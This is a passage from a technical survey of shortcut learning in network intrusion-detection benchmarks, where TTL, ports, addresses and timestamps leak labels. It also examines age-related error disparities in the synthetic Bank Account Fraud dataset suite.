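|---|---|---|
| Source address starts with | 59.166.0 | 175.45.176 |
| TTL of packets from the source | 31 | 254 |
| TTL of packets from the destination | 29 | 252, or 0 where there was no reply |

The attack TTLs fit a starting value of 255 after one and three hops, and the benign TTLs fit a starting value of 32 after the same numbers of hops. A starting value of 64 for the benign traffic would require 33 hops, but the testbed has two routers. If these starting values are correct, both kinds of traffic traveled equally far, and their TTLs differ only because of the configuration of the machines or the traffic generator.

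Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested how well TTL predicts the label across the whole dataset. After deleting addresses, ports and timestamps, they ranked the remaining 38 features by three measures of association with the label, and a TTL feature came first on each. A random forest given any one of the three TTL features had a higher AUC than one given all 38. They could think of no plausible reason why TTL would be so informative in a real network, and they compare it to a "hidden label".

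Without the TTL features, the random forest was still 99.27% accurate. Accuracy is a weak measure here because the error rates imply that only about 5% of the flows were attacks, so always guessing "benign" would be about 95% accurate. But the forest also caught 92% of attacks and flagged only 0.36% of benign flows. As with PhiUSIIL, a test on the same dataset can't show whether the remaining features describe attacks or identify the machines that sent the traffic.

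### An earlier case from 1999

The problem is older than UNSW-NB15. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network under attack for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) reports that many of the attacks stood out simply because their packets had a TTL of 253.

To find similar artifacts, they wrote a detector that was too simple to work on a real network. It checked one byte of each connection-opening packet and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training data. They tested it on 177 attacks, first with the simulated traffic alone and then with real traffic from a university server mixed into both the training and test data.

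| Byte examined | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The detector caught 45% of the attacks when it used the third byte of the source address. The four best systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. After the real traffic was added, the detector caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, probably because real visitors come from so many addresses that it had seen nearly every possible value of that byte in training.

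### Removing suspect features in stages

Atif and Ali tested whether removing such features helps a detector work on a second network. They used versions of two benchmarks in NetFlow, a standard format for flow records. The first NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15 had only eight features, none of them TTL. The version they used, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, has 43 features, including the smallest and largest TTL in each flow, so a detector can use the TTL shortcut again.

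They looked for suspects with a single-feature test:

1. They deleted the port numbers and an identifier for DNS queries (lookups of domain names), which left 38 features.
2. For each feature, they trained a decision stump, a rule with one threshold, to predict the label.
3. They measured the stump's F1 score on held-back flows and investigated any feature that scored above 0.90.
4. They repeated the test after each round of removals.

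The classes were equal in size, so flagging every flow would score about 0.67. The test can miss shortcuts because one threshold can't isolate a value in the middle of a range. If benign traffic had TTLs of 62 and 254 and the attacker's traffic had a TTL of 125, a stump would do poorly even though TTL identified the attacker perfectly. A deeper decision tree could isolate the middle value.

The suspected features were the two TTL features, four packet-length features, and three TCP features (the server's flags and the largest window size in each direction). The window size is the amount of data a machine will accept at once. Atif and Ali removed these groups in stages. They trained XGBoost on the UNSW data and tested it on both that data and NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2, which comes from a Canadian testbed.

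| Removed | Features left | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network | Attacks missed on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| All three groups | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

Without TTL, the detector was still nearly perfect on its own network but missed almost every attack on the other one. Removing nine features instead of two lowered the same-network score by only 0.0006. Atif and Ali conclude that the leak is spread over many features, so deleting one or two columns cannot remove it.

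Suppose five features each identify the sending machine correctly for 90% of flows, with independent errors. A majority vote among the five is right for 99.1% of flows. If a researcher deletes two of the features, a majority vote among the other three is still right for 97.2%.

Differences between the attacks cannot fully explain the poor transfer. The two benchmarks contain almost entirely different attacks, so a detector could fail on the second network even if it had learned only about attacks. But all three tests used the same attacks, and performance improved greatly when the TCP features were removed. Something about those features had worsened the model's performance, at least once the packet lengths were gone.

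It is less clear why removing the packet lengths made things worse. Atif and Ali suggest that the lengths carry some information about attacks that holds on both networks, as well as traces of the equipment. They did not test this, and they did not use SHAP or a similar method to check which features the models relied on. They also give no result for the full set of 38 features, so the effect of removing TTL alone is unknown.

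The score of 0.81 is probably optimistic as well. They chose the 29-feature set because it did best on the Canadian network, then reported its performance on that same network. Even there, the model flagged 27.5% of benign flows. If 1% of flows were attacks, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. A language model fine-tuned on the same 29 features flagged 78% of benign flows and scored 0.66, slightly less than flagging every flow would score. Removing the suspect features helped in only one direction, because XGBoost's score fell to 0.07 when they trained it on the Canadian data and tested it on the UNSW data.

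### Addresses and timestamps in an IoT dataset

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a newer benchmark of 3.61 million flows from a network of connected devices such as sensors. About a fifth of the flows are attacks. One machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories combined. The seventh category is ARP spoofing, in which an attacker tricks devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. Nearly all of those flows came from the victims and a central data hub.

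The timestamps also reveal the labels, because the dataset's creators recorded the normal background traffic first and then ran the attack categories one after another in separate periods.

Roy and Minu compared four learning methods on four sets of features. The behavior set has 55 features, such as packet sizes, traffic volumes and the time between packets. The timestamp set adds six absolute times to these. The full set has no timestamps but adds six host identifiers, two ports and 12 fields about applications and protocols. The remaining set is the full set without the host identifiers. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the benign and attack classes:

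| Method | Full set | Host identifiers removed | Behavior only | Behavior and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 88.4% | 88.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Neural network | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Linear model | 89.9% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Removing the host identifiers changed almost nothing, which is surprising because one machine sent nearly all the attacks in six categories. The ports and application fields may identify the same machine. The machine may also have sent a lot of benign traffic, which would make its address a weaker predictor of attacks. The 99.5% is the share of attack flows that came from this address. Roy and Minu do not report the share of the address's flows that were attacks, which is needed to judge how well the address predicts an attack.

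Three of the methods scored about four points higher when the ports and application fields were removed too. Roy and Minu take this as evidence that the models had overfitted to those fields. They may be right, but each figure is an average of only three runs with different captures in the test set, and most of the averages in the first three columns have a standard deviation of six to eight points. With so few runs, the gain could depend on which captures were tested.

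The evidence about timestamps is stronger. LightGBM improved by nearly seven points when it received the six timestamps, and its results varied much less between runs. It caught 99.5% of the ARP spoofing flows, up from 36% with behavior alone. LightGBM is built from decision trees, which can use two thresholds to mark out a period and give every flow in it a higher suspicion score. A linear model can only score later times higher or lower overall, so it can't single out several separate periods, and its result did not change.

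The neural network got worse on average, mainly because it caught only 72.5% of denial-of-service flows, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Those figures would be consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 18%, so a single failed run may account for most of the decline.

Removing shortcuts can also reveal that a detector never learned to recognize an attack. In DNS beaconing, an infected device sends small, regular signals to its controller inside ordinary-looking DNS queries. Three of the four methods caught 28% of these flows with the full set of features and none with behavioral features alone. Roy and Minu attribute the 28% to the models memorizing the attacker's address. But the behavioral set also lacks ports and application fields, so the comparison doesn't show which of the removed fields mattered.

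### What a split by capture misses

For these tests, Roy and Minu put every attack capture (a continuous recording of traffic) entirely in either the training or the test set. They also tried the usual random split of flows with LightGBM:

| Features | Attack recall, split by capture | Attack recall, random split | Macro-F1, split by capture | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 80.6% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
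| Host identifiers removed | 79.7% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Behavior only | 89.3% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Behavior and timestamps | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

A random split raised recall by up to 14 points, probably because the model had already seen other flows from the same recordings. False alarms also became more common, so macro-F1 did not rise. With the behavior features, precision fell from 87% to 73%. Judged by macro-F1 alone, the random split might seem to be the harder test.

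Splitting by capture did not expose the timestamp shortcut, because the test captures for each attack come from the same period as its training captures, and a model that has learned the period still recognizes them. To expose it, a researcher would need to test on attacks and normal traffic from a new period, or compare results with and without the timestamps, as Roy and Minu did.

### Destination port on its own

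Researchers keep the destination port more often than the other identity fields, because it indicates which service an attacker is targeting. Port 80, for example, is for web traffic. D'hooge and colleagues tested how well the port alone predicts the label. For each of ten datasets, they deleted every other feature, balanced the classes so that guessing would be right half the time, and trained a small random forest. NSL-KDD has no port number, so they used its service field instead.

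| Dataset | Accuracy from destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| NSL-KDD (service field, random split) | 90.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

The port predicts the label best when attackers and simulated users contact different services. In CIDDS-002, the only attacks are port scans, in which an attacker tries many ports to find open services, while the simulated users keep to a few. Predictions from the port are least accurate when both groups use the same services, as in one part of ISCX-IDS2012, where nearly all the attacks target web servers on port 80 that the simulated users also visit. There, predicting the label from the port is only 57.9% accurate.

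A model that uses only the port can have high recall and still raise many false alarms. In CIC-DoS2017, the model caught every attack by treating web traffic as malicious and everything else as benign, but it also flagged 57% of the benign flows left over after balancing.

A random split also exaggerates how useful the port is. On NSL-KDD's own test set, which includes attacks on other services, accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 90.0% on a random split. The official training and test sets of UNSW-NB15 leave out the port but keep a related service field, which gave an accuracy of only 56.7%.

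D'hooge and colleagues recommend that researchers always remove the destination port. The field is useless if every port in a dataset has the same proportion of attacks, and it is a shortcut if the proportions differ. The advice is sound for these benchmarks, because their designers decided which services the simulated users would visit. It is less convincing for a live network, where a sudden series of connections to unused ports helps distinguish a scan from normal traffic. As with the app-store rule, the test also doesn't show how much a model with other features relies on the port.

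The other identity fields were also predictive on their own. The source address often gave perfect results, and timestamps were about 70% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% accurate on the other datasets that have them. Even the source port, which the operating system assigns automatically, was between 60% and more than 90% accurate.

Like TTL, the source port can reveal the operating system. On the researchers' own computers, Linux chose source ports from 32768 to 60999 and Windows from 1025 to 65535. If all the attackers in a balanced dataset used Linux, everyone else used Windows, and both systems chose evenly from these ranges, about 56% of the Windows flows would have a port that Linux never uses. A rule that labelled those flows benign and the rest malicious would be 78% accurate.

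### Identifiers in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of packets but leaves the addresses, ports and other header fields readable. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in 19 datasets of encrypted traffic. Most of the tasks were to identify the application or malware family that produced the traffic, so the results are only indirectly relevant to separating attacks from normal use.

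They ranked every header field by its adjusted mutual information with the label:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\max(H_X, H_Y) - E[I]}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. $E[I]$ is its average value over random shuffles of the labels, and $H_X$ and $H_Y$ are the uncertainties of the field and the label. The adjustment matters for fields with many values. A serial number unique to each packet determines every label in the dataset, so its mutual information is as high as possible. But it is equally high after any shuffle, so its AMI is zero.

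Addresses and ports were among the highest-ranked fields in all three kinds of task. A genuine signal also has a high AMI, so an expert has to decide which high-ranking fields are shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues next replaced some fields with zeros and measured the accuracy of two classifiers on six datasets. These are the results for NetMamba, a neural network pretrained on network traffic:

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports removed | TTL removed |
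|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware and benign apps) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Ransomware (malware families) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 39.7% |

Removing addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, and the same happened with the other classifier, a decision tree. Most of the losses were small, so other fields could largely replace addresses and ports. TTL mattered much less than in UNSW-NB15. Each of these tests has between 10 and 30 classes, and a few starting TTL values can't separate that many as neatly as they separate two groups of machines.

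They also found that window size depends on the connection. They compared the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. Window size changed far more (2.36) than TCP packet length (0.06) by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This may help explain why the UNSW detector transferred better after Atif and Ali removed the window sizes.

### Legitimate uses in a live network

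Addresses, ports and TTLs can help a detector that models normal traffic on its own network. Wang and colleagues do not recommend removing them everywhere, and say they may help in controlled industrial networks. If the same machines have exchanged the same messages for years, a message from a new address is worth investigating. A detector that relies on this would have to learn a new set of addresses at the next site.

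Whether a new address is suspicious also depends on the service. Mahoney and Chan explain that an unfamiliar address connecting to SSH, a password-protected service for remote login, may indicate someone guessing passwords. The same address would be normal on a public website, which anyone can visit. Mahoney and Chan recognized that something was wrong with the 1999 data because many of the attacks that detectors caught by address were on public services.

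TTL can help detect forged addresses. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2016), in *Carrier-Grade Anomaly Detection Using Time-to-Live Header Information*, recorded two weeks of traffic on a large Internet connection and found that 69% of the IPv4 machines that sent several packets always had the same TTL. If packets from one address normally arrive with a TTL of 57 and one arrives with 118, another machine may have sent it. But routes change, and the TTL varied for nearly a third of these machines, so Scheitle and colleagues expect a difficult trade-off between false alarms and missed forgeries.

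In this use, the detector compares a packet's TTL with those of earlier packets from the same address, so no particular TTL counts as malicious. A model trained on individual benchmark flows can't make that comparison.

### When an address stands for people

TTLs, ports and addresses are technical fields, not legally protected traits. But a detector that flags traffic because of its address can affect the people who use that address, which may belong to one person's home connection, a company's office or an Internet provider that serves a single region. Mahoney and Chan note that many older detectors used source addresses because these addresses help identify the user.

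Suppose 1,000 employees reach the Internet through one shared address, and one of their computers is infected and sends a lot of malicious traffic. If 5% of the flows from this address are attacks, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, then by Bayes' rule the higher base rate makes the odds of an attack about 10 times greater for every flow from the office. That is a legitimate reason to look for the infected computer, but a poor one for blocking the other 999 employees. Records from inside the company's network could separate their traffic from the infected computer's.

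If most of a detector's training attacks came from addresses in one country and most of its normal traffic did not, it could learn to flag honest users there, as can happen with country names in phishing emails. Deleting the addresses might not prevent this if TTL, the time of day or other fields are proxies for distance and location. UNSW-NB15 can't be used to measure the harm because its users are simulated. Measuring it would require normal traffic from real users in known regions.

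Many providers also reassign addresses, so a detector that has learned to distrust one may end up penalizing its next user.

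## Bank-account fraud and the age of the applicant

A bank that screens applications for new accounts sometimes rejects honest people. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud suite so that researchers could study how such errors are distributed across groups. The suite has six datasets, each with one million synthetic applications modeled on real ones. Each application has 30 features, including the applicant's age, income and employment status, which the paper lists as possible protected attributes. The paper focuses on age. In the real data, applications from older people were about twice as likely to be fraudulent as those from younger people.

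In bank-account fraud, fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity. Once they have an account, they quickly use up its credit or receive illicit payments through it, and the bank bears the loss. The age on a fraudulent application is therefore that of the claimed identity, not necessarily the fraudster's. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters may prefer to pose as older people because banks give older customers more credit.

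### From real applications to synthetic ones

The real applications came through a large consumer bank's online platform over eight months. Jesus and colleagues turned them into synthetic data in five steps:

1. They trained 200 versions of LightGBM on the real data, took the five best, and pooled the 30 features that each used most. This gave 43 features, which they cut to 30 by hand.
2. They added random noise to protect the applicants' privacy and replaced exact ages and incomes with ranges.
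3. They trained 70 generative adversarial networks. In such a network, one part generates artificial rows while another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first part to generate more realistic rows.
4. They drew 2.5 million rows from a network and kept one million, so that the number of applications and the fraud rate in each month roughly matched the original. For 20 of the 70 networks, this was impossible.
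5. They chose the network whose data gave the best results when they both trained and tested a detector on it. They also made sure that no synthetic row exactly matched a real one.

The monthly fraud rate ranges from 0.85% to 1.5% and is higher in the later months. Detectors are trained on the first six months and tested on the last two, as the bank's own detectors would be.

### Three disparities and six datasets

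The suite varies three properties of the data. Below, $A$ is the age group, $Y$ the label and $X$ the other features.

- **Group-size disparity** means that the groups are not equally large. With $N$ groups, $P(A=a) \neq 1/N$.
- **Base-rate disparity** means that fraud is more common in one group, so $P(Y) \neq P(Y\mid A=a)$. The paper calls this prevalence disparity.
- **Separability disparity** means that the features distinguish fraud from honest applications better in one group than in another.

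Jesus and colleagues give the condition $P(X,Y) \neq P(X,Y\mid A=a)$ for separability, which a difference in base rates alone would also satisfy. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use a condition that excludes base rates, $P(X\mid Y) \neq P(X\mid Y,A)$. Their example is a feature that estimates whether an email address is fake. If fraudsters who pose as older people tend to use fake addresses, the feature will expose more fraud among supposedly older applicants, even if both age groups have the same fraud rate.

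| Dataset | Older share | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Fraud easier to detect among the younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | Not changed |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Not changed |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Not changed |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Variant IV, training | 50% | 0.3% | 1.7% | Not changed |
| Variant IV, test | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% | Not changed |
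| Variant V, training | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Yes |
| Variant V, test | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | No |

The researchers produced the first two disparities by choosing which synthetic rows to keep. For the third, they added two artificial features that separate fraudulent from legitimate applications more clearly in the younger group. All six datasets come from the same generator, so any other links between age and the features in Base also appear in the variants.

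The paper's summary of the variants also lists a global fraud rate of 1.8%, which conflicts with its figures for the groups. For the Base variant, the group figures give an overall rate of 0.77 × 0.9% + 0.23 × 1.8% ≈ 1.1%. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), which uses Base, also reports about 1.1%.

Papers also differ on where the older group begins. Jesus and colleagues describe it as applicants over 50, while *Fair for a few* (2025) counts people of exactly 50 as old. The difference matters because the published data gives ages by decade and codes everyone from 50 to 59 as 50. Applying the "over 50" rule to those codes would put everyone in their fifties in the younger group. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires knowing which rule each one used.

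### A weak correlation in the Base dataset

The published shares give this approximate attribute-label table for Base:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4,140 | 225,860 | 230,000 | 1.8% |
| Younger | 6,930 | 763,070 | 770,000 | 0.9% |
| Total | 11,070 | 988,930 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% |

Age is only weakly associated with the fraud label by most of the measures used for the other datasets. The phi coefficient is about 0.04, compared with 0.61 for HTTPS in PhiUSIIL. The single-attribute rule labels every application honest, so its accuracy is 98.9%, the same as that of the majority guess. Only the odds ratio, about 2.0, suggests that age could make a difference.

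The age gap is much larger in the errors of trained detectors. Jesus and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of honest applicants, since banks often impose such a limit to avoid losing customers, and measure the share of fraud it catches. To measure fairness, they divide the lower of the two age groups' false-positive rates by the higher, so 1 means equality. The best detectors on Base had a ratio of about 0.3, with honest older applicants flagged more often than younger ones.

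If the test months have the same mix of applicants as the whole dataset, this ratio means that about 3.3% of honest younger applicants and 10.9% of honest older ones are flagged. Older people would then make up 23% of honest applicants but about half of those wrongly flagged.

The ratio should be read alongside the rates themselves. False-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would give almost the same ratio as 3.3% and 10.9%, but far fewer legitimate applicants would be denied an account.

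### One threshold, two false-positive rates

An invented example shows how a small difference in base rates can have this effect. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 80,000 of them younger with a fraud rate of 1% and 20,000 older with a fraud rate of 2%. These are roughly the proportions in the bank's original data. Apart from age, the detector's evidence consists of a warning level, which is equally informative in both groups:

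| Warning | Share of frauds | Share of honest applicants | Probability of fraud, younger | Probability of fraud, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 2% | 16.8% | 29.0% |
| Moderate | 32% | 4% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| None | 28% | 94% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The bank rejects everyone whose probability of fraud is at least 10%. Younger applicants reach that threshold only with a strong warning, so their false-positive rate is 2%. For older applicants, a moderate warning is enough, and the rate is 6%. The ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's is 0.33, close to the benchmark result. The bank also misses 60% of fraud in the younger group but only 28% in the older one.

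This result assumes that the scores are calibrated within each age group, meaning that 14% of older applicants with a score of 14% are fraudulent, and likewise for every other score and for younger applicants. Here, the detector has to use age to be calibrated in both groups. A detector that used only the warning level would give every applicant with a moderate warning a score of 8.9%, which would be too high for younger applicants and too low for older ones. But with the same 10% threshold, it would reject only applicants with strong warnings, and both groups would have a false-positive rate of 2%.

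Pombal and colleagues use an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova derived in work on predicting reoffending. If $p$ is a group's base rate,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{recall}.$$

The ratio of the younger group's value to the older group's is 0.49 for the base-rate term, 1.21 for the precision term and 0.56 for recall, and the product of these ratios is 0.33. If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and recall, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the detector makes no false alarms or catches nothing.

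### Results on the variants

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 configurations of LightGBM on each dataset without a fairness constraint. On Variant I, where the age groups have equal fraud rates, many models had more equal false-positive rates than on Base. The results also varied more from model to model, and the older group is only a tenth of the data.

On Variant II, the ratio was about the same as on Base. The researchers call this a surprise, because older people's applications are almost five times as likely as younger people's to be fraudulent on Variant II, compared with twice as likely on Base. A rough calculation also suggests that the ratio should have been lower on Variant II. In this calculation, the evidence other than age follows the same two bell curves in both age groups, one for fraud and one for honest applications. The curves are far enough apart for a detector to catch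 55% of fraud at a 5% false-positive rate. A calibrated detector would then have a ratio of about 0.45 on Base and 0.14 on Variant II. The best models were near 0.3 on Base and no less fair on Variant II.

Base rates therefore probably explain only part of the gap on Base, and features tied to age may explain the rest. Variant II is harder to understand as a result, because it has the same features. Its group sizes are also equal, so comparing it with Base involves two changes at once.

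Models caught a larger share of fraud with Variant III's extra features than on Base, while the ratio of false-positive rates between age groups stayed similar. In Variant V, those features stop helping after the training months. Models caught much less fraud than on Variant III, and the false-positive rates were no more equal across age groups.

Variant IV most resembles the datasets in which the collection process created the correlation. In the training months, the odds of fraud are nearly six times as high for older applicants as for younger ones, but in the test months the two groups have the same fraud rate. Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II, where the difference persists, because part of what they had learned no longer applied. The models that did best on Base were not necessarily the best on Variant IV or Variant V, so a bank that chose a detector by its results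 in a stable period could choose the wrong one.

### How the choice of model interacts with the data

Pombal and colleagues studied the same disparities in more than 500,000 real applications to a large European bank. They assigned each application to an artificial group, A or B, rather than using the applicants' ages, which let them control exactly how the group related to fraud. They generated ten versions of each setting and trained six kinds of model, with 50 configurations of each.

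| Difference between the groups | False-positive rate | Share of fraud missed | Effect of hiding the group from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | Equal on average | Equal on average | Not needed on average |
| More fraud in A | Higher in A | Lower in A | Balances the error rates |
| Fraud easier to detect in B | Higher in A | Higher in A | Widens the gap in false positives |

Two groups can be treated equally on average across datasets but very differently in individual ones. When one group made up only 1% of the data, some models treated it much better or worse by chance. Suppose the test set has 125,000 applications, about a quarter of the total. A group of 1% then has about 1,250 people, and a detector that flags 5% of them would flag about 62. Chance alone could make that 47 or 77, which are rates of 3.8% and 6.2%. These rates are at the edge of the common "80% rule", which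 requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's.

When the groups differed only in their fraud rates, hiding the attribute was enough because the other features contained almost no information about it. Real ages and genders are harder to hide. Kamalaruban (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, removed attributes such as gender from detectors trained on synthetic payment data and found no improvement in fairness, probably because other features acted as proxies for them.

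Hiding the group from the model can do harm when fraud is easier to detect in one group than in the other. A model that is given the group can learn to rely on the two added features only for B. Without the group, it may apply B's pattern to everyone and flag honest members of A who fit it. Equalizing the fraud rates would not help, since they are already equal.

The direction of this gap may depend on the threshold. If the features didn't help identify which members of group A were committing fraud, and the group's fraud rate were 1%, a calibrated detector would score every member at 1%. A 10% threshold would flag none of them, so group A would have fewer false positives than group B. Pombal and colleagues allowed 5% of honest applicants to be flagged, which calls for a much lower threshold when fraud is this rare.

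Random forests had the most unequal and variable error rates when fraud was easier to detect in group B, but the most equal ones in the other settings. Logistic regression had more balanced false-positive rates when the groups differed in their fraud rates than when they differed in how easy fraud was to detect. A bank therefore can't choose a fair type of model without knowing which disparity its data has.

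### Newer results and attribution scores

Some recent results on the suite are unreliable. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization for Fair and Explainable Spiking Neural Network-Based Financial Fraud Detection* (2025) reports a model that catches 90.8% of fraud on Variant I with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. But it also reports that the model clears only 52.6% of honest applicants, which implies a false-positive rate of 47.4%. The stated accuracy of 98.6% is inconsistent with both false-positive rates and is the same as that of another model in the results that flags nobody on Variant I. The paper's false-positive ratios for age, most of them above 0.98, need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

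*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* has a different goal on Base, which is to make predictions that would stay the same if the applicant's age were different. Its method nearly achieved this with little loss of performance. This does not guarantee equal error rates across age groups, because the groups can still differ in their fraud rates and other features.

No published study appears to compare attribution scores with error rates by age on this suite. The invented example shows why the comparison would be useful. In it, the log-odds of fraud are the sum of a term for the warning level and a term for age, so the SHAP formula for linear models applies. The coefficient of age is ln(99/49) ≈ 0.70, which gives a score of +0.56 for older applicants and −0.14 for younger ones. The mean absolute score for age is 0.23, half the 0.46 for the warning level. Age would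 therefore rank last of the two features, yet it triples the false-positive rate of older applicants.

Comparing scores between groups has a similar weakness. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes a screening test that compares the SHAP values of a model's ten most important features across demographic groups. On the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, the paper found no significant differences and concluded that those features were not demographic proxies. In the example, the scores for the warning level would also be nearly the same in both groups, so the test would miss the problem unless age itself were among the features compared. Counting false positives by group would reveal it.

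A more informative method is to explain one kind of error within one group. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) does this for a model that predicts loan defaults without seeing income. Among high-income defaulters whom the model had rated safe, the interest rate lowered the predicted risk most, with a mean SHAP value of −0.355, compared with −0.092 for the next feature. Lenders had given high-income defaulters lower rates than low-income ones (a median of 14.49% against 15.31%), so the rate partly reflected the lenders' judgment of income and passed it on to the model. A similar analysis of older applicants whom a fraud detector wrongly flagged could help identify proxies for age.

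The result could also depend on how the analyst represents age. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and grouped ages into ranges before computing the explanation. For one person in census data, age fell from first to fifth in importance, and its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.37. Models trained on the fraud suite already receive age by decade, but an analyst who merged the decades into "younger" and "older" for the explanation could still change age's rank.

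### What the synthetic data can show

The suite is most useful for controlled comparisons, because researchers can change the fraud rates and keep the generator the same. An auditor usually has only one dataset from a bank and can't find out how a detector would have behaved if older customers had been targeted less. Feedzai, the fraud-prevention company where most of the creators worked, published the official repository, *Bank Account Fraud (BAF) Tabular Dataset Suite*. It includes the code for sampling the variants and training the 100 models, but the generator is not public, for privacy reasons.

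The suite is less suitable for estimating how a detector would perform at a real bank. Jesus and colleagues report how much fraud LightGBM caught at a 5% false-positive rate with different combinations of real and synthetic data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Synthetic | Real | 62.7% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 56.0% |
| Real | Synthetic | 37.2% |

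A detector trained on real applications caught half as much fraud when it moved to synthetic ones. Some useful patterns must have been lost or altered along the way. The added noise accounts for a small part of this, since it lowered the result on real data only to about 70%. The correlations between individual features and fraud also changed. The two strongest, 0.090 and 0.089 in the real data, fell to 0.050 and 0.037. (The paper says that only one feature changed direction, but its own figures show two, both with correlations close to zero.)

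The paper does not give the ratio of false-positive rates on the real data, so the ratio of 0.3 on Base may not hold for the bank's customers. The generator reproduced the fraud rates of the two age groups fairly well. But the ratio also depends on how age relates to the other features among honest applicants, and the published checks do not examine that relation separately. The creators warn against using detectors trained on the suite at a real bank.

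### Does a higher fraud rate justify using age?

The case for using age is that it lets a bank stop more fraud with the same number of false alarms. In the example, rejecting older applicants with a moderate warning stops 128 frauds and turns away 784 honest people, about six for each fraud. Rejecting younger applicants with the same warning would stop 256 frauds but turn away 3,168 honest people, about twelve for each fraud. A bank that wants to minimize false alarms per fraud stopped will treat the two groups differently. Jesus and colleagues note that losing a few percentage points of performance can cost millions.

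*Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) discusses a similar setting, online payments from countries with different fraud rates. It argues against requiring equal rejection rates for every country, because that would ignore real differences in fraud. It considers equalized odds more suitable, but proposes a relaxed version because the standard one gives false positives and false negatives equal importance.

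The objection is that the 784 honest older applicants did nothing to raise their group's fraud rate. If the explanation about credit limits is right, fraudsters raised it by pretending to be older. Honest people would then lose access to an account because fraudsters find it useful to impersonate people their age. The loss is serious because EU law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account. Better fraud detection also protects older people from identity theft, but the people it protects are usually not the ones it wrongly rejects.

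A technical fix does not settle who should bear the errors. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing fairness methods on four other datasets and found that they moved unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total. In the example, giving both groups a false-positive rate of 2% would mean that the 784 older applicants were no longer wrongly flagged, but it would also let through the 128 frauds.

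If the bank does not have to reject every applicant it flags, it could ask those with a moderate warning for further proof of identity. An honest applicant would then be delayed but could still open an account. Using age to decide whom to ask would still burden older people more, but the harm would be much smaller than that of rejection, and the check would provide evidence about the individual.

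Even a bank that considers age a legitimate signal has to keep measuring fraud rates by age, because fraudsters can change which identities they use, as in Variant IV. It can measure these rates reliably only for the applications it accepts, since it rarely learns whether a rejected applicant was honest.

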